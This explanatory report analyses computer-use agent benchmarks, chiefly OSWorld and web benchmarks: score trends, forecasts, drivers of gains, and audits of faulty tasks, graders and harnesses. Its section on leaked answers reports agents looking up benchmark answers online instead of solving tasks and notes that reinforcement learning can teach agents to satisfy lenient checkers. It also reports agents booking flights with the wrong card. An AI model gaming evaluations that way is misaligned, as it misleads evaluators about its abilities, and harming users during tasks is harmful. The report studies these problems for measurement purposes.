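For OSWorld, $o_0 = 0.1224/0.8776 \approx 0.139$ and $o_1 = 0.85/0.15 \approx 5.67$. The odds grew about 41-fold, or 5.3 doublings, so they doubled about every 4.9 months. Based on the standard errors of the two scores, the 95% interval for this doubling time is roughly 4.4 to 5.5 months. Common statistical models of test-taking also use odds, because they assume that equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success on each question by a constant factor.

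The choice of unit can even decide whether progress seems to be speeding up:

| Period | Score | Points per month | Time for odds to double | Time for failures to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to January 2025 | 12.24% to 38.1% | 2.9 | 4.2 months | 18 months |
| January to September 2025 | 38.1% to 61.4% | 2.9 | 5.8 months | 12 months |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 61.4% to 85% | 2.6 | 4.9 months | 7 months |

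Progress appears to slow slightly when plotted in points per month and to accelerate sharply when plotted by failures. The odds have changed at a fairly steady pace, with some noise, so they are probably the best single summary of this series.

The noise may come from combining results from two versions of the test. When XLANG Lab re-ran the model behind Operator on the repaired version, its best score was 31.3%, while OpenAI had reported 38.1% on the original. The runs also differed in harness and step budget, so we can't attribute the gap to the repair alone. But if the table uses 31.3% instead, the doubling time is 5.3 months for the first period and 4.4 months for the second, and the apparent dip in 2025 becomes a speed-up.

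Every run on the official board uses the repaired version, so using only that board avoids joining scores from two versions. Among single models without extra tools, the best score rose from 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) in late July 2025 to 86.0% (Fable 5) at the start of August 2026. Among all systems, it rose from 60.8% to 90.2% over nearly the same period. The failure rate fell to a quarter in both cases, and the odds of success doubled every 4.1 months for single models and every 4.5 months for all systems. So the long-run doubling time of 4.9 months doesn't depend on the change of version, and if anything the pace was slightly faster over the last year.

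These calculations assume that an agent could reach 100%, but the true ceiling is lower if some checkers reject correct work. With a ceiling of 95%, the move from 85% to 90.2% would have closed about half of the remaining gap (from 10 points to 4.8) rather than about a third. The higher the score, the more a growth rate depends on how many tasks are broken. For the same reason, extrapolations soon stop meaning much. Doubling every 4.9 months from June 2026 would take single models to 95% around February 2027 and 99% around February 2028, but a test of 361 tasks can't measure 99% if even four of them are faulty.

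### Forecasts and outcomes

*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, forecast that the computer-use agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, up from Operator's 38%. At the start of August 2025, the best agent of any kind on the official board was CoACT-1, with 60.8%. At the usual pace of doubling, agents would close that 4.2-point gap in about six weeks. Agent S3 was the first on the board to pass 65%, reaching 69.9% in early October by making ten attempts at each task.

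The forecast looks worse if it refers to products that ordinary customers could use, which is closer to what the scenario describes. The best single model in July 2025 scored 43.9%. Single models passed 65% about four months late, in November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with a reported score of 66.3%. On either reading, the forecasters were right that scores would rise quickly but a little too optimistic about the date. Extending the trend in odds as scores rose from 12.24% to 38.1% would have given a prediction of about 60% for July 2025, almost exactly what the best system achieved.

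When XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, released the repaired version in July 2025, it wrote that the benchmark was "far from saturated", with substantial room left below human level. That was true at the time, when the best system's success rate was 84% of the human rate. But agents reached the human rate within about half a year, and within twelve months they had cut the failure rate to a quarter of what it had been.

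In July 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared models' time horizons across fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimated that horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software, mathematics and science questions. The best models of the time had horizons of an hour or more in those fields, but the same generation of models had horizons of only a minute or two on computer-use tasks. METR also found that horizons were growing at similar rates in both groups, so computer use was behind but not clearly falling further behind.

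That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The median OSWorld task took a person 112 seconds, so an agent that completes 85% of the tasks has a time horizon longer than most of them. OSWorld could measure the horizon of one or two minutes that agents had in 2025, but it has too few long tasks to measure today's horizon precisely.

### What drove the gains

Developers of closed models publish little about how they train them, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much each cause contributed to the rise. Results on the official leaderboard allow some comparisons in which one factor changed and most others stayed the same.

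The first cause is training on recorded demonstrations. A person carries out a task while software records each screen and click, and the model learns to produce the person's next action from the same screen. In July 2025 XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading models mainly to large collections of such recordings. In its own tests, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model from Alibaba that can read images, scored 3.9%. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere trained that model on demonstrations with written reasoning added, and the resulting model, OpenCUA-32B, scored 34.8%.

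A model that only imitates human demonstrations gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because people who know what they are doing rarely click the wrong menu. Reinforcement learning in virtual machines provides that practice. The developer gives the model a task and lets it try many times. A checker grades each attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Because virtual machines can be copied and reset, thousands of attempts can run side by side.

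Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained a small model, AutoGLM-OS-9B, partly in this way. It scored 48.0% in September 2025, a few points above the July score of Claude Sonnet 4, a general model. AutoGLM had some advantage because it could also act by running code, which Sonnet 4 could not.

Some of the improvement came without any special training in computer use. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 23.0% in the July 2025 re-run, while the older GPT-4o scored about 5%. XLANG Lab took this as a sign that better general models would also be better at using computers. The same o3 reached 56.0% inside an agent framework, or harness, called Agent S2.5, so the harness contributed at least as much as the model. Sun Linjun, the founder of Intelligence Indeed, likewise said that his company's record came from its harness, which it had refined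 over seven years with 6,000 business customers, and not from the underlying model. He sells the harness, and his claim is hard to check because the leaderboard entry doesn't name the model.

The last cause is search, in which the agent tries several ways of doing a task and keeps the best. In the simplest version, the agent makes several complete attempts and a model picks one. With GPT-5, Agent S3 averaged 62.6% on single attempts and reached 69.9% when choosing among ten. But each attempt starts from the beginning, so an agent that makes a mistake after nine correct steps has to repeat all nine.

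Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, built an agent that can return to the point where things went wrong. It treats the task as a tree in which each node is a state of the computer and each branch is an action or a short series of actions:

1. From the current node, the model proposes up to five different next actions. The program discards near-duplicates, such as two clicks on the same button a few pixels apart.
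2. The agent tries each action, and a model compares the resulting screens with one another and gives each a value from -1 to 1.
3. The program passes the best value back up the tree, so that every earlier node records the most promising result found below it.
4. It then chooses where to explore next, and repeats the process up to 20 times or until the task is done.

For the choice in step 4, the program gives each branch $a$ a priority and follows the branch with the highest one:

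$$\text{priority}(a) = B_a + c\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $B_a$ is the best value found so far along that branch, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has taken it, $n$ is the sum of these counts over all branches from the same node, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on a route that looks good.

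With GPT-5.2 as its model, Agent Alpha scored 77.29% on OSWorld. The effect of the search is clearer in a test with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, where Agent Alpha scored 64.27% and Agent S3, with three attempts per task, scored 54.29%. Most of the benefit depended on how the program used the values. When Tang and colleagues had it pass back the average value instead of the best one, the score fell to 45.42%, because several bad routes pulled down the average even when one route was good. When the model judged each screen separately instead of comparing them, the score was 57.96%.

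On the tasks they completed, Agent Alpha took an average of 1,117 seconds and Agent S3 took 313, so part of Agent Alpha's ten-point gain may reflect more computing. Trying more than five actions at each node, or searching for more than 20 rounds, brought little further improvement.

This kind of search also relies on being able to return to an earlier state. In a virtual machine the harness can restore that state, although Tang and colleagues found that errors in restoring it caused some of the remaining failures. An agent working in a real email account can't unsend a message to test whether a different one would work better.

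## How far can the published scores be trusted?

Measurement error can explain a difference of five or ten points between two agents, but not a rise from 12% to about 90%. Many announced records are improvements of only five or ten points. A task may be faulty, a grader may misjudge a run, the harness may help or hinder the model, and an agent may find the answer without doing the work. Some of these errors raise scores and others lower them, so taking a few points off every result wouldn't correct for them.

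### Faulty and changing tasks

Epoch AI audited OSWorld after the 2025 repair, when the best agents scored almost 70%. One researcher examined every task, and a second reviewed a random sample of those judgments. They concluded that serious errors invalidated about 10% of the tasks, or some 36 of 361. Epoch AI says many other AI benchmarks have a similar error rate.

Some errors make a task harder than it should be. One task is to find rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the checker also requires noon as the time of day, which is not in the instruction. Another checker has 24.93 as the correct price, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Other errors make a task too easy. In one task, a user whose spreadsheet is at 260% zoom asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit", and the checker passes any lower zoom, even an unreadable 10%.

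The errors can raise scores as well as lower them, so a 10% error rate doesn't limit scores to 90%. An agent can pass a leniently checked task without doing it properly, and it can pass a badly specified one by guessing what the checker will accept.

Many more tasks are ambiguous without being invalid. One asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides. That could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. Epoch AI's two researchers disagreed about whether a reasonable person could work out the intended meaning. An agent that operates the software perfectly can still fail such a task, so the score partly measures how well the agent interprets instructions. A good assistant should also be able to do this well, because real requests are often this vague.

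The tasks also change over time. About 10% depend on live data from the internet. The checker for one hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. The maintainers have also changed about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 repair. If a third of those edits made an impossible task passable for a capable agent, that agent would gain about three points without having improved. The edits make the test better, but they make scores from different years harder to compare. Two agents tested in the same month faced nearly the same tasks, including the faulty ones.

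Epoch AI was also concerned that many OSWorld tasks need little or no clicking through programs. An agent can do about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. For another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One task, for example, is to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which an agent can do with a few lines of code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet packages even though its harness included no tool for running code.

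For someone who just wants a spreadsheet fixed, a script is as good as a series of clicks. The difference matters more when predicting how an agent will do on the web. A visitor to an online shop can't edit the shop's files, so success through scripts on a desktop is weaker evidence than success through clicks that an agent can get through a checkout page.

*WebArena Verified*, an audit of WebArena by a team at the software company ServiceNow, clarified ambiguous task instructions, repaired checks that did not match the instructions, and added inspections of the website's stored data after tasks that change something. It also averages results by template, so a template with many versions doesn't count more than one with few.

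Agents now have to answer in fixed fields, stating what kind of operation they performed, whether it succeeded and what data they found. If a task is impossible, the agent has to choose the right reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", rather than just say it can't be done. The format also prevents the checker from misreading correct answers. For the one agent the team tested, the changes reduced false negatives (real successes that the checker rejects) by about 11%. An agent that does the work but fills in the fields wrongly will still fail, though the team says modern models rarely have trouble with such formats.

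### Graders that misjudge runs

In April 2025 Xue and colleagues challenged the published scores of browser agents by running six agents on Online-Mind2Web and having people grade every run. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Browser Use, an open-source agent with a reported score close to 90% on WebVoyager, completed 30.0%, slightly less than the 30.7% completed by SeeAct, a much simpler agent from early 2024.

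The two benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their graders. Online-Mind2Web has harder tasks, and Operator's success rate on its easy ones was 83.1%, not far from its WebVoyager score. But Xue and colleagues also found that WebVoyager's model judge was unreliable. With GPT-4o as the model, its verdicts matched human ones on only 73.9% of runs. One main reason was that it accepted false claims in the agents' closing messages.

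A second re-test, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), kept WebVoyager's websites but changed the tasks and grading. It examined all 643 original tasks and found 11 problems with how researchers define and run them. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of them now past, and testers replace these in different ways. A date far in the future can require more clicks through a calendar. Some tasks use the word "book" when the agent only needs to find a hotel. A model could answer about 15% of the tasks from memory or with one search, such as a question about the men's 100 metres world record. An agent that gets stuck on the intended website can also switch to another one.

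Researchers, most of them at Emergence AI, rewrote the benchmark as 535 tasks, named the required website in each and had people grade the runs. Operator scored 68.6% overall, ranging from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com. So a large part of the drop from 87% seems to come from stricter tasks and grading, and less from unfamiliar websites. Emergence AI builds its own web agents, so it has an interest in a low score for Operator. Still, its graders agreed with each other on 95.9% of runs.

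Even a fairly good model judge can move a score by more than ten points. Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge's verdicts with human ones, using two different models to do the judging:

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |

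The figures for Operator can be broken down further. Let $p$ be the success rate according to people, $q$ the rate according to the judge, and $d$ the share of runs on which they disagree. Each disagreement is either a false pass, where only the judge accepts the run, or a false failure, where only the people do. The two shares add up to $d$, and the difference between them is $q - p$. Therefore

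$$\text{false passes} = \frac{d + (q - p)}{2}, \qquad \text{false failures} = \frac{d - (q - p)}{2}$$

With GPT-4o, the judge's verdicts differed from human verdicts on 18.2% of Operator's runs, and its score was 10.5 points too high. In 300 runs, that means about 43 false passes and 12 false failures. With o4-mini, the verdicts differed on 16.3% of runs and the score was 3 points too low, which means about 20 false passes and 29 false failures. The o4-mini score is close to the human one mainly because these roughly 49 errors nearly cancel out.

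The errors would not cancel out for a much better agent. When running on o4-mini, the judge rejected 29 of Operator's 184 real successes, or about 16%. If it kept rejecting successes at that rate, an agent that completed every task would score about 84%. The rate may well be lower for newer agents, because Operator's runs were unusually long and gave the judge more screenshots to review. But a model judge that errs this often can't reliably distinguish a 90% agent from a 97% one.

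Human grading is therefore more important at the top of the leaderboard. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists two agents with human-graded scores above 97%, so the highest results do not depend on a lenient model grader. Careerflow, the benchmark's official grading company, charges developers $3,500 to grade a full set of 300 runs and donates part of the fee to the university group behind the benchmark. Several reviewers judge each run, but it would be better if the companies under test didn't pay for the grading.

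Checkers make mistakes too, and on web benchmarks they have tended to be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks. People agreed with 83.8% of the checkers' passes, but the checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that people considered successful. On WebArena tasks, people accepted 55.1% of the runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the checkers accepted 30.8%. Model judges were too lenient. Even for the best judge in the original comparison, about 30% of the runs it passed were failures.

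Later audits also found that some runs recorded as failures had succeeded. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed all 150, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was broken.

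| Benchmark | Recorded failures examined | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task requires the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery. In WebArena, the checker rejected an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed. On the 104 runs they all reviewed, one AI model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one group of people marked 20.2%.

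A wrong-verdict rate measured on weaker agents probably understates the rate for better ones. Suppose an agent fails 180 of OSWorld's 361 tasks, and 32 of those failures (18%) are the benchmark's fault. A better agent that avoids 100 of the genuine mistakes still fails 80 tasks, and if the same 32 are among them, 40% of its recorded failures are the benchmark's fault. As agents' scores rise, their remaining failures are therefore weaker evidence of what they can't do.

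Strict checkers can also distort comparisons between two versions of one agent. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings. In each setting, they found 9 to 14 successes that the checker had missed, which added 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points to the score. In one set-up, raising the step limit from 15 to 25 reduced the success rate recorded by the checker from 29.7% to 26.1%. After human review, the rates were 35.2% and 34.5%, so the apparent drop almost disappeared.

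These two audits didn't look at runs that the checker had passed, so they can reveal errors that make scores too low but can't rule out that false passes offset them. *AgentRewardBench* examined both kinds of error and found that checkers' missed successes outnumbered their false passes, but its agents date from early 2025.

### The same model in different harnesses

When Anthropic fixed its harness, the scores of models it had already tested changed. Steel.dev records that a new result for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs of up to 100 steps, replaced the earlier 79.6%. gentic.news reports that the limit on text per turn rose from about 16,000 tokens to 128,000. If a model failed because its zoom tool didn't work or because it reached the token limit before it finished reasoning, the old score understated what it could do. The corrected score is more accurate, but a reader who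 compares a new model's score with an old model's uncorrected one will mistake some of the harness's improvement for an improvement in the model.

Scores from different teams can vary just as much. Anthropic reported 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified for Claude Opus 4.8, while *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 77.3% in its reference harness. The lower score would reduce the model's lead over the human baseline from 11 points to 5, which is about one and a half standard errors. Whether agents had clearly passed that baseline by May 2026 therefore depends on which harness one considers representative.

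In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), at Princeton University and elsewhere, tried to remove this problem by testing nine models on nine benchmarks under common conditions, in 21,730 runs. They found only two of those benchmarks on which anyone had previously tested four or more of the listed models with the same harness.

On the leaderboard's page for *Online Mind2Web*, GPT-5 scored 42.3% with the SeeAct harness and 32.0% with Browser-Use. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with one of these harnesses and 36.7% with the other, so GPT-5 ranks above it with SeeAct and below it with Browser-Use. The leaderboard is useful for seeing how harnesses affect scores, but not for finding today's best agent, because the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

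Even scores from the same harness aren't always comparable. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a service without changing its name. Intermediaries may also serve compressed versions of a model under the same name.

StateAct, from Salesforce, shows how much a harness can add and how easily readers can misunderstand the result. Most computer-use agents look at screenshots, which leave out a lot, such as whether a spreadsheet total comes from a formula or was typed in. StateAct's main agent uses code to read and edit files and program data, and passes subtasks that require looking and clicking to a helper agent. Another instance of the model then checks the saved result, using the instruction and the computer but not the main agent's account of what it did.

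On OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of longer tasks, this harness raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 20.6% to 26.9%, at about a ninth of the cost per task. That is about seven more of the 108 tasks, so some of the gain may be chance. On OSWorld-Verified, the rate rose only from 77.3% to 78.4%. The final check was good at catching missing or unsaved work, such as a calendar with only 8 of 14 events. But it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it repeated the main agent's reasoning and reached the same wrong answer. A model judge that misunderstands a task in the same way as the agent could also approve wrong results.

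The announcement of *StateAct* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, says that adding Salesforce's own 31-billion-parameter model raised the score on OSWorld-Verified from 66.9% to 81.1%, and describes this as a small model "punching far above its weight". But according to Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was the main agent in the 81.1% run, and the small model only did the clicking. Opus 4.8 alone scored 80.9% on the same measure, which was partial score, not success rate. The 14-point rise therefore comes largely from putting a much stronger model in charge, and doesn't show that a 31-billion-parameter model can do the work alone.

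Whether a better harness counts as progress depends on what the score is for. A customer gets the model and the harness together, and doesn't care which one prevented a mistake. But measuring how fast models are improving requires running old and new models in the same harness, to separate out gains from the harness. A gain also matters less if the harness only suits one benchmark. For its WebArena run, *Surfer 2* (2025) added short prompts for each category of site, and a user's next website may have no such prompt.

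StateAct passes this test better than most, because its harness also raised Opus 4.8's partial score on a Windows benchmark from 41.6% to 50.6% and on AndroidWorld from 69.0% to 81.9%. Its advantage probably shrinks on other people's websites, where an agent can read the page's code but not the files behind it.

### Leaked answers and lenient checkers

OSWorld's tasks and checkers are public, and its virtual machines have internet access, so an agent could in principle find the benchmark online and download the finished file that the checker expects. Epoch AI knew of no case of an agent doing this.

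Agents have done similar things on other tests. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of runs on four of their nine benchmarks. They found agents looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face to get the answer instead of solving the task. They also found that a harness for a customer service benchmark had leaked data about its tasks, and they discarded those results. NIST, the US standards agency, reports a few cases in which agents found answers to cybersecurity exercises online.

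These cases don't show how often leakage affects computer-use scores. When a test runs on a copy of a website, the tester can stop the agent from looking up answers by blocking the rest of the internet. On the live web, searching is part of the task, and Dong and colleagues recommend recording the agent's sources so that someone can check them afterwards.

Answers can also reach a model during training. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to train on Online-Mind2Web, but it can't check whether they comply. Even without the answers, training a model on similar tasks with similar checkers will improve its results on the public tasks more than on others. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so an agent may learn to satisfy a lenient checker without doing what the user wanted.

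The best way to address these worries is to test models on new tasks. Artificial Analysis did this with office tasks, and three models scored 98%. The models can't have memorised the answers and had no access to scripts, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of the rise on OSWorld, at least for office programs. The result is weaker evidence about shops, booking sites and other places where nobody has run a comparable test.

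Some harmful actions barely affect a score. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that detects this error counts it as one failed task, the same as if the agent had given up at the start, although a customer would much prefer that the agent give up.

### Before comparing two scores

Two scores are easiest to compare when one team has run both agents on the same tasks, in the same month and with the same grader. Published scores rarely meet all of these conditions, so it helps to check the following:

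- **Version of the test.** Anthropic's chart of its Sonnet models uses the original OSWorld for models before Sonnet 4.5 and the repaired version from then on, as a note beneath it explains. TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs* gives the rise from 14.9% to 72.5% as a single series.
- **Number of tasks.** For *Web$hell* (2026), researchers ran 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified because they couldn't download the copy of Wikipedia that the others need. The "hard" subset of that benchmark has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract and 258 in ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, the released software.
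- **Success rate or partial score.** On OSWorld-Verified the two are close, at 77.3% and 80.9% for Opus 4.8. On OSWorld 2.0 they are 20.6% and 54.8%, so mixing them up would make an agent look more than twice as good.
- **Step budget and tools.** Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* shows partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, both with 150 steps. But GPT-5.5 had a tool for sending actions in batches and Opus 4.7 did not. Yang and colleagues list Opus 4.7's best batched result at 48.9% and GPT-5.5 at 49.5%, which is practically a tie.
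- **Grader.** If a model judged the runs, its name matters, as the two WebJudge scores for Operator show. So does the procedure: *Surfer 2* used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for some WebArena checks.
- **Models and attempts.** A score may belong to several models working together, or to the best of ten attempts. The name in the headline may be that of the smallest model involved.
- **Records of the runs.** Other people can re-grade a result only if the developer releases enough evidence. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots from their two AI reviewers, the number of missed successes they detected fell from 14 to 8 for one and from 10 to 6 for the other.

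## What does a score of 80 to 90 percent show?

An agent that scores 80 to 90% on OSWorld can usually do a short, common job in a familiar program, such as duplicating two slides or exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. Epoch AI similarly says that an agent with a near-perfect score can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 basic actions, and 5% need more than 50. One unusually long task, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions. The score is therefore weak evidence about work that takes a person an hour or more.

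### New office tasks

The best evidence that this ability extends beyond OSWorld comes from the office tasks on which three models scored 98%. For each task, Artificial Analysis put the files in a real OneDrive folder (Microsoft's online storage) and gave the model a short brief. The web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint draw much of their interface as a picture, so the model couldn't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code and had to look at the screen. It had 120 turns for most tasks and could send several clicks and keystrokes in one turn. A program then checked the saved files item by item.

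The 98% figures include partial credit, but the success rates can't be far below them. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks, so it completed about 96% of them in full. It lost points only on the other two, which required it to follow a drawn line. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol all scored at least 99.5% on the same 50 tasks.

Five models, including Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. In 2024, by contrast, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of failed runs. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading the screen. Artificial Analysis examined the mistakes of seven models and traced 48% to 100% of each model's lost points to such misreadings.

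Excel, Word and PowerPoint are among the most widely used programs, so the models have probably learned more about them in training than about most other software. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well the models would handle a program that few people use.

### What "above human" means

On OSWorld, "above human" means scoring higher than computer science students who had not used the programs before. Epoch AI thinks that when people took unusually long, they were often learning unfamiliar software such as the image editor GIMP. Xie and colleagues did not analyse why the students failed 102 of the 369 tasks. Epoch AI assumes that ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks all contributed.

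Faulty tasks could explain many of the students' failures. If a tenth of the tasks were faulty and the students failed all of those, they completed 267 of the 332 sound ones, or 80%. The share of faulty tasks was probably higher, because the students took the test before the 2025 repair. If it was a fifth, the same calculation gives 90%. These are upper limits, because the students may have passed some faulty tasks, and an agent's score might also rise on a sound test. But part of an agent's lead over the published baseline may be due to faulty tasks that lowered the baseline.

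Practice also raises human scores. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), people completed 76% of 140 tasks on self-hosted websites on their first attempt and 81% when they repeated the same tasks immediately afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had matched the students on OSWorld, completed only 50% of the full set of 519 tasks on these sites. The comparison is rough, because people tried only a subset of the tasks and the agent was limited to 40 actions per task, but it suggests that a model can match people on one test and score well below them on another.

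Agents can also do well against more experienced people. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and 54 professionals on the same 100 simulated workdays, which involved handling mail, chat and a calendar among simulated colleagues. The average agent outscored the professionals on everything except discretion, such as keeping a confidence, where it did no better. So the inexperience of the people tested can't explain every result in which agents beat them. But an OSWorld score of 85% by itself shows only that the agent completes more short tasks than a student who is new to the software.

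### How a score can reach 90% when a tenth of the tasks are faulty

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks were invalid when Epoch AI audited them, but an agent can still pass some of those. Let $b$ be the share of faulty tasks, $v$ the agent's success rate on the sound ones and $w$ its success rate on the faulty ones. The score is then

$$S = (1-b)\,v + b\,w$$

With $b = 0.1$, the same score is compatible with quite different levels of ability:

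| Faulty tasks passed | Success on sound tasks if the score is 85% | Success on sound tasks if the score is 90.2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | Impossible (just over 100%) |
| Half | 89% | 95% |
| All | 83% | 89% |

If a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, an agent that scores 85% completes between 83% and 94% of the sound tasks. The agent at the top of the official leaderboard, with 90.2%, must then have passed at least one faulty task.

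The simplest explanation is that the maintainers have repaired more tasks since the audit. If they have fixed most of the faults, the 90.2% needs little correction.

Lenient checkers, such as the one that accepts any lower zoom, are another likely cause, since they don't lower any agent's score. The agent that scored 90.2% completed all 24 operating-system tasks. If errors were spread evenly, two or three of those tasks would be faulty, but with so few tasks there is about an 8% chance that none of them was faulty.

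The agent may also be tuned to the test, because a developer can read the public checkers, see which runs fail and adjust the training or the harness. An agent that has practised on similar tasks might choose noon in the car rental task whose checker requires that time, although an agent new to the benchmark would have no reason to.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what each checker required. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.1%, and GPT-5's rate in the Agent S3 harness rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. An agent that had learned the checkers' unstated requirements during training could gain a similar 3 to 11 points without getting better at using a computer.

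If fitting explains much of a high score, the agent should do noticeably worse on tasks from another source.

### Results on other tests

For *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, along with programs that check whether the tasks were done correctly. A task has about seven checks on average, and the agent has to pass all of them. The checkers' results matched human judgments on 113 of 120 runs. The table below compares *OpenComputer* scores with OSWorld scores that developers had published. Its last column compares the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$.

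| Model | OSWorld | OpenComputer | Odds of success divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 1.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 2.7 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 7.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 8.5 |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 18 |

Some drop is expected because the generator rejected short and trivial tasks. But that doesn't explain the whole drop, because it would have lowered the odds of success by roughly the same factor for every model. The odds fell by a factor of 7 or more for the three smallest models but by less than half for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, so those two models' OSWorld scores transfer fairly well.

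Small models may lose track more easily during longer tasks. Qwen-3.5-9B is a general model and EvoCUA-8B specializes in computer use, yet their odds of success fell by similar factors. Size is a weaker explanation for GUI-OWL-1.5-8B's results. It beat Qwen-3.5-9B by ten points on OSWorld but lost to it on OpenComputer, as one would expect if it had been trained mostly on tasks similar to OSWorld's.

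A larger model's score can also drop sharply on a different benchmark. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 305 tasks, some of them on unusual versions of Linux. The tasks average more than three programs and nine subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on OSWorld and completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks. Its odds of success fell by a factor of 1.6, similar to the drop for the better models on OpenComputer. MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters, fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and its odds fell by a factor of 7.5.

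MiniMax M3 did worst when the operating system or desktop was unfamiliar. It completed only 10.1% of the tasks on other versions of Linux or with a different desktop design, compared with 40.2% of those that test less common programs. Many of its failures were basic, such as missing the button that closes a window. Wang and colleagues suggest that models get little training on these systems because few businesses use them.

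The model judge that graded these runs agreed with people on 94.1% of subgoals, almost as often as an independent human reviewer did (95.6%). But one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole task, so small score differences between models on OSWorld-Pro mean little.

Yin and colleagues isolated the effect of website problems by setting each of 519 tasks on two sites, one normal and one with a single fault or complication. For example, a page may load slowly, the inbox may contain a phishing email, or the site may display "Saved" when the server has stored nothing. A competent user can notice each problem and work around it.

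Six browser agents, built on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, completed an average of 56% of the tasks on the normal sites and 33% on the altered ones. People's completion rate fell from 76% to 66% on their first attempt, and from 81% to 75% on a repeat attempt. On the altered sites, the agents failed about half of the tasks they had completed on the normal ones, although they would probably have failed some of these on a second normal run. Real websites often load slowly or return errors, so an agent's success rate on copies without these problems is probably higher than it would be on the real sites.

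### Time and cost per task

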